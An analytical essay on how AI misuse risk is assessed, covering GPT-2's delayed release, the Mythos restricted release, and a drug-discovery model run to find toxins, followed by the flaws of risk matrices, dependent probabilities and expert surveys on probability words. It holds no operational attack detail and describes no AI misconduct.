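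The timing of this assessment was good. OpenAI made its judgement before an irreversible step, and the delay produced evidence that nobody had in February. The weakness was that the company never said how much misuse it expected, or how much would have stopped the next release. Nine months without observed misuse could mean that the model was not very useful to criminals, that the delay had worked, or that nobody had noticed the misuse. The evidence therefore did not settle whether the original fear was exaggerated.

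### A drug-discovery model

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small American company examined its AI drug-discovery software from an attacker's point of view. The organisers of a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons control had asked the company to speak about possible misuse. To prepare, its researchers set one of their models to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the model listed about 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

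The researchers made none of the molecules. They had only a list of computer predictions, so they could not tell how many were correct or whether an attacker could produce any of the molecules. They also did not compare the results with what a chemist could have found without the model. The experiment showed that a misuse was conceivable and that a first step was easy, but it did not estimate the risk. Many people nevertheless took it as proof that AI had made chemical weapons easy to develop.

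It was more successful as a warning to other researchers. Urbina and colleagues called for better ethics training, controlled access to such models and a way to report suspected misuse. They also admitted that, despite years in the field, they had not thought about misuse before the invitation. The failure was that nobody had begun an assessment, either qualitative or quantitative.

### Claude Mythos Preview

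In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was skilled at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic feared that attackers would benefit faster than defenders could repair their systems. Instead of a general release, it gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations to find and fix flaws in important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

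Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system famous for its security. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also called the model "a step up" over earlier ones. According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the model completed all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

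Despite earlier improvements in measurement, the decision was still a qualitative judgement. In the document that accompanied the model, Anthropic rated catastrophic risks in phrases such as "very low but not negligible", and said that its safety policy had not required it to restrict access. It also acknowledged that the model had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so it relied more on trends and on the impressions of its own staff, which it described as "inherently subjective".

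*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, and some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. People outside those organisations could examine the assessment only after the announcement.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

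The review's conclusions about finding flaws were less certain. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, but the project had also brought a surge in spending, with Anthropic alone offering up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several other AI tools had already scanned, the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic estimated that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 6,202 serious flaws, but it is unclear how many an older model would have found with the same budget.

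This review improved on the original judgement by separating two skills that Anthropic had described as one leap. But the seven-month figure measures capability, not risk. The review also appeared on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this model came with safeguards meant to block hacking. Anthropic may have made its own calculations privately, but the public numerical review came too late to inform either decision.

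In a November study, Mosk examined what followed the restricted release. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which had no access, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56% without any reduction in attacks.

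The result is still reassuring in one respect, because publishing so many more flaws could have helped attackers and apparently didn't. It can't show how much harm the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The advantage may also have been brief. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries and concluded that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

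### Would numbers have helped?

Most of the failures the two audits found would probably have happened with numerical assessments too. If an ICLR reviewer had written "5% chance of serious misuse within two years" instead of ticking a box, the authors would already have collected their data and run their experiments, and the reviewer would still have lost all influence when the conference rejected the paper. The 15 hacking papers that recognised dual use and reported no countermeasure are similar, because their authors had seen the danger but lacked a reason to act on it.

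Numerical risk estimates could even make the incentives worse. If a conference rejected every paper with an estimated risk above 5%, many authors would submit estimates just below 5%. They would be assessing their own work, and reviewers would have hardly any data to check the estimates against. A reviewer can see at once that an ethics section is missing, but finding an optimistic assumption in a calculation takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

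The qualitative form is partly to blame, because it allows an author to mention a danger and then stop, as happened in those 15 hacking papers. Someone who has to compare an estimate with a limit must at least reach a conclusion. A qualitative review can also require one, and USENIX Security now asks for an explicit decision in words. The case for numbers is stronger with GPT-2, where a forecast of how much misuse to expect would have given OpenAI something to check in November.

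Neither audit compared qualitative reviews with numerical ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the problem comes from the form of assessment. A conference could test this by asking some reviewers for ratings and others for probabilities, at the proposal stage for some projects and at submission for others, and then tracking what the researchers did. Without such an experiment, the best evidence for blaming timing and incentives is that the authors made concessions while reviewers could still affect the outcome and dropped them afterwards, although the concern had not changed.

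Nishi and colleagues propose remedies that would work with either qualitative or quantitative assessment. Authors resubmitting a paper would have to disclose earlier flags in confidence, and an independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the concern remained. Conferences could also require a short ethics submission before the main research begins. The first proposal seems to require fairly little work. The second would need many more reviewers, and they would have to assess the research before there is a model to test, when a numerical estimate is hardest to make.

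## What the mathematics says about ratings and calculated probabilities

Even careful, honest assessors can make mistakes because of the form in which they express risk. Some of these mistakes follow from arithmetic alone, so finding them doesn't require an audit. They affect both ratings and calculated probabilities.

### How a matrix can rank hazards backwards

In a small example of a risk matrix, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst loss under consideration. Each scale has a cut at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below the cut, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Likelihood times severity gives the expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions.

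| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.1 | Medium | 0.065 |

An organisation that deals with medium hazards first would start with B, although A has more than twice the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing risk to an average, but giving extra weight to severe losses can't justify this ranking, because C is frequent and mild and also comes ahead of A.

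In all three hazards, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Suppose every hazard the organisation faces follows this pattern, so that more severe hazards are less likely. Hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low, but their expected losses are all above 0.125. The rest are rated medium, but their expected losses are all 0.125 or less. Anyone who uses the matrix to decide whether a low or a medium hazard has the larger expected loss will therefore be wrong every time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time.

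Cox described risk matrices as "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises (*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, 2008). Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu expect this pattern to be common, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare (*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, 2015). AI misuse probably follows the same pattern, since spam is far more frequent than any catastrophe.

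Wide categories also give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. In the small matrix, a medium hazard can have an expected loss anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.5. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum engineering magazine's summary of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives the example of a top category that covers all losses above $20 million. That category includes both a loss just over $20 million and one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

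Because the categories overlap, the small matrix is certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is rated low and the other high. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, one random pair in eight meets this condition. Cox puts the share for typical matrices at less than 10%.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for these problems in Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively related, as Cox's proof requires. The calculated risks of the infections rated low varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. But no infection rated low had a higher calculated risk than one rated medium until the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the same trend. They concluded that the matrix "should not be abandoned wholesale". This was a fairly weak test of the matrix, because only two of the twelve infections were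 rated medium and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV.

### Why adding or multiplying scores has no fixed meaning

Many assessors number their risk categories and then do arithmetic with the numbers. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) explains the objection to this using Stevens's classification of scales. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades, only the order has meaning. Differences also have meaning on an interval scale, such as temperature, and ratios have meaning on a ratio scale, such as weight. Risk categories are ordinal, so any other set of numbers in the same order would describe them equally well.

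Suppose hazard D is in the lowest of five likelihood categories and the highest of five severity categories. Hazard E is in the second-highest likelihood category and the middle severity category. Which hazard ranks higher depends on how the assessor numbers the categories.

| Numbering, from least to most serious | Operation | D | E | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Multiply | 5 | 12 | E |
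| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a lower result is worse) | Multiply | 5 | 6 | D |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Add | 6 | 7 | E |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Add | 17 | 12 | D |

The judgements are the same in every row. Numbering varies in practice. Of the 30 oil and gas papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed, five gave lower scores to more serious risks and the others gave them higher scores. According to JPT, small changes to the boundaries between categories could also produce large changes in the ranking.

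Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives the car a higher rating than the plane, 6 against 4, although the car leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200.

Weights don't solve the problem. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, and finds no explanation for either number. Wall describes the score as a product of the two weighted values, but the printed scores are sums. In a product, the weights would not change the ranking, because they would multiply every score by 0.24. A catastrophe that almost never happens ranks above a negligible event that is almost certain when the weighted values are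 added (2.8 against 2.6), but below it when they are multiplied.

The averaging in RAND's biosecurity guidelines has the same flaw. If one person answers 1 and another 5, treating 3 as their average answer assumes that the steps between categories are all equally large.

Adding likelihood and severity scores does make sense if each category covers a factor of ten. The category number is then roughly a logarithm, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities themselves. A hazard that is ten times as likely and a tenth as severe as another gets the same total, which is correct because the expected loss is the same. Multiplying the scores is still meaningless, and two hazards in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

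Software security relies heavily on such scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses an equation to rate how severe a software flaw is, and critics have called features of that equation "non-intuitive and unjustified". NIST (2022) tested whether the equation captures the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. Even perfect agreement with those experts would not show that the scores match the harm attackers do. OWASP, a software security organisation, has built a scoring scheme for AI agents on a newer version of CVSS, with ten factors that can amplify the risk. The scheme's documentation includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales.

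### What a well-designed matrix can do

A matrix can still separate extreme cases. In the small matrix, every hazard rated high has a larger expected loss than every hazard rated low. Cox calls this property weak consistency, and it may be enough for an institution that only wants to screen out trivial projects.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer at MIRI, an AI safety institute, uses a matrix in this way. The engineer extends an industrial matrix to include human extinction caused by AI and takes a likelihood of 5% to 10% from a survey of AI experts. The engineer argues that the risk would still far exceed what industry accepts if the likelihood were several orders of magnitude lower. A risk that extreme can be placed in a cell without a precise figure. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because it sets a whole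 field's total risk against the yearly risks of individual projects.

Better matrix design can also remove some errors. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, which distinguish better between hazards when some are thousands of times larger than others.

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, correct another kind of reversal, which they found in weather warnings. Suppose forecasters assign separate probabilities to moderate, severe and extreme rain, and issue a warning if any of the three is at least 10%. Forecast A gives each category 9%, so they issue no warning. Forecast B gives moderate rain 11% and the others 0%, so they issue a yellow warning. Yet the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in forecast A and only 11% in forecast B.

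Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories, so that forecasters estimate the chance of moderate rain or worse, severe rain or worse, and extreme rain or worse. Forecast A now gets at least a yellow warning. An assessor of misuse could similarly estimate the chance of at least ten victims, at least a thousand, and so on, which would produce a rough version of Kaplan and Garrick's curve. Because Taggart and Wilke define every category numerically, they can also score the forecasts against what happened.

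These repairs require numbers, so they turn a qualitative matrix into a semi-quantitative one. It is also unclear how much matrices help in practice. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Vatanpour and colleagues recommend them mainly as a way to start a discussion.

### When the steps depend on one another

Replacing categories with probabilities avoids these problems but introduces others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each one 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

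Suppose a single skill decides every step. One attacker in ten has the skill and completes all five steps, and the other nine fail every step. The success rate for each step is still 10%, but the chance of completing the attack is now 1 in 10. It can't be higher, since attackers can't complete all five steps more often than they complete any one of them.

The error is still large in a less extreme case. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, while the others succeed about 2.2% of the time. The average success rate for each step is again 10%, but the chance of completing all five is about 3.3%, more than 3,000 times the figure for independent steps.

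Analysts can avoid this error by assuming, when they estimate each step, that the earlier steps have succeeded, as in the orchid calculation. In the mixed case, an attacker who completes the first step is probably skilled, so the estimate for the second step should rise from 10% to 64%. But testing a single task on its own gives only the 10% figure.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Like Touzet and colleagues, they found that most current models of AI risk ignore the dependence between parts of an attack. An AI model that is good at one part is likely to be good at others, because its abilities tend to improve together.

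Including these connections takes a lot of information, because a model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten have forty-five. Even correct figures for every pair don't always determine the chance that all the steps succeed, because three or more steps can depend on one another in ways that those figures don't include. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra parameters may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

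It can be simpler to model the common cause. The mixed case needs only three numbers: the share of skilled attackers and the success rate of each group. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some variables influence others, do this more generally. But they can become very large, since a step that depends on ten yes-or-no factors can require 1,024 probabilities.

### What a quiet record can prove

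Analysts might hope to check a low probability against history. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of *N* years without one is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

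The 3 in 3/*N* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The value *p* = 3/*N* is the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance, because if the true chance were any higher, a record of *N* years with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound doesn't show that the true chance is likely to be close to 3/*N*.

After 80 years without a disaster, the upper bound on the yearly chance of one is about 3.75%. Suppose one analyst puts that chance at 0.15%, or one disaster in about 670 years, and another puts it at 1%, or one in a century. The probability of 80 years without a disaster is 89% under the first estimate (0.9985⁸⁰) and 45% under the second (0.99⁸⁰). The record therefore fits the lower estimate about twice as well, but it would not be surprising under either. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability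 of about 66%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster, and lowering it to 0.15% would take about 2,000.

AI has a much shorter record. The 3/*N* shortcut is inaccurate for very small *N*, but the exact formula still works. If a form of misuse became possible four years ago and hasn't happened yet, the upper bound on its yearly chance is 53%. This bound assumes that the chance stays constant, but models improve every year and attackers adapt.

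The same arithmetic applies to tests, including software tests. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% per attempt, and it applies only to attempts like those in the test. More frequent events can provide better evidence. If a model of AI fraud predicts one enormous fraud a century and a hundred small ones a year, analysts can at least check the prediction about small frauds. This helps them judge the prediction about the enormous fraud only if both kinds have similar causes. Jackson and colleagues also note that few people document the near misses that could provide such evidence for catastrophic AI risks.

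### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Some calculated probabilities are so small that no record could ever test them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

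Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would most likely have been flawed.

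A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. The flaw can be in the background theory, the model or the calculation:

- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
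- Model: the designers of a 1954 nuclear test predicted at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out part of the reaction.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Krisper makes a small calculation error when arguing for quantitative methods, giving the car's yearly leak as about 100 litres instead of 26.

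Ord and colleagues applied their argument to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety estimate for the American RHIC collider used about 30 steps to put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw that experts had overlooked in an important safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to make the observation if it hadn't. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, which is lower than the original, so discovering the flaw didn't reveal any additional danger.

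Some estimates for CERN's larger collider were even smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability that the collider would create a dangerous black hole, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. When a calculated probability is that small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

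Errors can also make an estimate too high, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower and could be much higher. They also address the objection that no activity could ever be safe enough, because the possibility of error never disappears. They answer that independent arguments can reduce that possibility, as in a later CERN analysis that gave three separate reasons why black holes would be harmless.

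They also apply the argument to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, a 10% chance that one in a million is right would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the weakest point, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually the hardest part to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion, twice the report's figure. A flaw in the argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so anyone claiming a much larger risk needs a reason to think that disaster is plausible if the argument fails.

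Analysts of AI misuse often have such a reason. The calculated probability of the five-step attack was 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the steps are not independent and the mixed case is correct, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.033, or about 1 in 3,000, which is more than thirty times the original estimate. The same kind of doubt would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

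### What bands, intervals and sensitivity analysis repair

Analysts have three common ways to show the uncertainty in an assessment. They can use numerical bands, give an uncertainty interval for each estimate, or run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes.

| Problem | Numerical bands | Intervals | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without a fixed meaning | Yes | Yes | No |
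| Very different risks with the same rating | Only if the bands are narrow | Yes | No |
| Reversed rankings | Overlaps give a warning | Overlaps give a warning | Shows which inputs would change the order |
| Steps that depend on one another | No | Only if the analyst includes the dependence | Shows how much it matters, if the analyst varies it |
| Too few past events | Wide bands can express the doubt | Wide intervals can express the doubt | Shows whether the doubt affects the decision |
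| A wrong model or missing scenario | No | No | Rarely |

Probability bands widen quickly when they are multiplied. If each of five steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of completing all five is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000. Treating the bands as intervals usually gives a narrower result, because the estimates are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If the analyst treats each band as a 90% interval, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and independent errors, the top of the combined interval is about 170 times the bottom instead of 100,000 times. This calculation still assumes that the steps themselves are independent.

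Sensitivity analysis can miss the same problem. Raising the probability of any one step from 10% to 20% only doubles the result, to 1 in 50,000. The analyst has to change the assumption of independence to see the result rise to 3.3%.

Jackson and colleagues think sensitivity analysis is useful for finding inputs that hardly affect the result, since errors in those matter less. They caution that a stable result can still be wrong, and that there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against. They recommend using several models with different assumptions. Such models may give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a company needs to know. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculation independently, and that a team of critics try to demonstrate the danger. For the five-step attack, at least one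 model would have to drop the assumption that the steps are independent. Otherwise, all the models could give the same wrong estimate of 1 in 100,000.

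## Experiments and surveys on words, numbers and expert judgement

The person who acts on a risk estimate may understand it differently from the person who made it. The estimate may also be poor because the experts who supplied it were guessing. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have studied both problems, though mostly with climate reports, floods and foreign politics, and rarely with AI.

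### What a "serious possibility" means

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had agreed on the wording together without noticing that they understood it differently. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

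Kent responded with a table of five phrases. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. He wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted they were right about the readers. He also saw a problem with his table, because a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but a reader who sees "improbable" may stop worrying.

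For a companion article, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on 41 expressions. These are some of the analysts' answers:

| Expression | Most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% |
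| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Respondents agreed fairly well on the everyday words, but their answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. Even agreement within ten points means little for rare events. The form offered only multiples of ten, so analysts who took "some slight chance" to mean 1% and those who took it to mean 0.001% couldn't show the difference. For a catastrophic misuse of AI, that difference could determine whether a model should be released. Wark also found that policy officers consistently took the expressions to mean lower probabilities than analysts did, although the survey was informal and people who disliked the idea probably didn't reply.

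### Defining the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines its terms for probability, as Kent wanted. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether these definitions work in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had intended. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

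| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without a printed range, the median reading was the same for "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The test itself may have caused some of this confusion, because three of the sentences contained double negatives. One said that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

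The table of definitions hardly helped. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers could have meant. For the four terms above, 6% of these ranges fitted the definitions when readers had no table, and 14% when they had it. Printing the defined range in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the definitions, compared with 53% when the sentence had no range.

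A later study repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) says that readers in all 25 samples placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when the numbers were printed too. Budescu partly blames the definitions, since most people don't use "very unlikely" for anything as extreme as "under 10%". When he and his colleagues based the boundaries on ordinary usage instead, about 40% of readings fitted them, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions.

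These results suggest that if an AI company calls a 1% risk "very unlikely", it will alarm some readers much more than it meant to. Printing a numerical range with the phrase reduces the misunderstanding but doesn't show where the number came from. Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC uses two kinds of statistics to calculate its likelihoods, so even the defined terms don't all express the same sort of probability.

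### Reading a risk matrix

Risk matrices have mathematical flaws, but people can also misread a matrix that has none. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. The experiments used the likelihood categories from the National Risk Register, each covering probabilities five times as high as the one before.

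Their harder questions asked people to compare changes in risk. For example, one flood defence might lower a likelihood from category 4 to category 3, and another might lower a different likelihood from category 2 to category 1. Both changes are one step on the matrix, but using the middle value of each category, the first is a drop from 15% to 3% and the second is a drop from 0.6% to 0.1%.

In the first experiment, people who used a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of the 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.2 for people who read a short text instead. The difference was too small to rule out chance. In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues changed the category labels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. It still rose when they excluded the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly.

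Better labels are therefore an easy improvement, but people still got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. Most participants were new to matrices, and there were too few experienced users to tell whether the design matters to them. Expertise may not protect people from every error, though. In the leaflet *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu describe studies of coloured matrices in which people preferred to spend money on moving a risk from one colour to another. The most numerate people showed this bias most often. An AI developer with a red, amber and green matrix might similarly choose a safeguard that moves a risk into a green cell over one that prevents more harm.

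### What rounding costs

If readers misunderstand words, assessors could give numbers instead, but that only helps if the numbers contain real information. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to introduce the question of whether the difference between 30% and, say, 40% means anything when it comes from someone's judgement.

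Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about events such as elections and nuclear tests. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

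They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider category and recalculated the scores. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much the average score worsened. "Superforecasters" are the project's top 2% of performers.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories used by US intelligence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
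| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three equal categories | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two equal categories | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. If a forecaster says 98% and such events happen 98% of the time, the average score is 0.0196. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% more than doubles the score, to 0.0411, although both scores are good.

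Low, medium and high ratings therefore lose information, and they lose more when the assessor is good. Most forecasters lost very little with seven categories. Superforecasters lost much less with the official set than with seven equal categories, probably because the official set has narrow categories at the two ends, where their forecasts were most informative. This is a reason for assessors of rare harms to put most of their categories at the low end of the scale.

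Friedman and colleagues didn't ask anyone to forecast in words, so their results can't show whether people think better in words or in numbers. They also assumed that readers take a category to mean its midpoint. The experiments on IPCC terms suggest that real readers would lose more accuracy.

### Why rare catastrophes are different

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Someone assessing a model release may need to look years ahead, and nobody knows whether judgement stays as precise that far out.

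The probabilities are also much lower. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman commented that precision helped especially with very rare events. This was clearly true of the superforecasters. For forecasters as a whole, rounding forecasts between 0% and 14% to a single value made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Under another scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median, which suggests that many people who said 1% or 2% were overconfident.

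Even the best forecasters in the tournament had little chance to show that they could tell one very small probability from another. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, someone who says 1% will have an average Brier score only 0.000081 worse than someone who says 0.1%. If the true chance is 30%, someone who says 40% will score 0.01 worse than someone who says 30%, a difference over 120 times as large. Detecting the smaller difference would take a huge number of questions, though a tenfold error in the probability of a catastrophe matters a great deal.

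### The Lugar survey

One survey of experts on catastrophic attacks is old enough for its forecasts to be checked against events. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists in security and weapons control, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is often cited for a 50% chance of an attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons within five years, although Lugar never asked respondents for that figure.

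The survey asked how likely each type of attack was over five years and over ten. The nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The median answer was 10% for five years and 20% for ten, and the averages were 16.4% and 29.2%. Nine of the 82 people who answered the five-year question said 50% or more, and six said zero or close to it. For a radiological attack affecting a major part of a city, the median was 25% for five years and 40% for ten.

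Lugar produced the 50% figure himself by combining the experts' answers. He warned that multiplying the separate risks would be wrong because they were not independent, then gave a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten, without explaining his method. The average ten-year estimates were 29.2% for nuclear, 32.6% for biological, 30.5% for chemical and 40% for radiological attacks. The chance of at least one attack would be 80% if the four risks were independent and 40% if they overlapped as much as possible. Lugar's 70% is within that range, but the experts' answers were not enough to determine the right figure.

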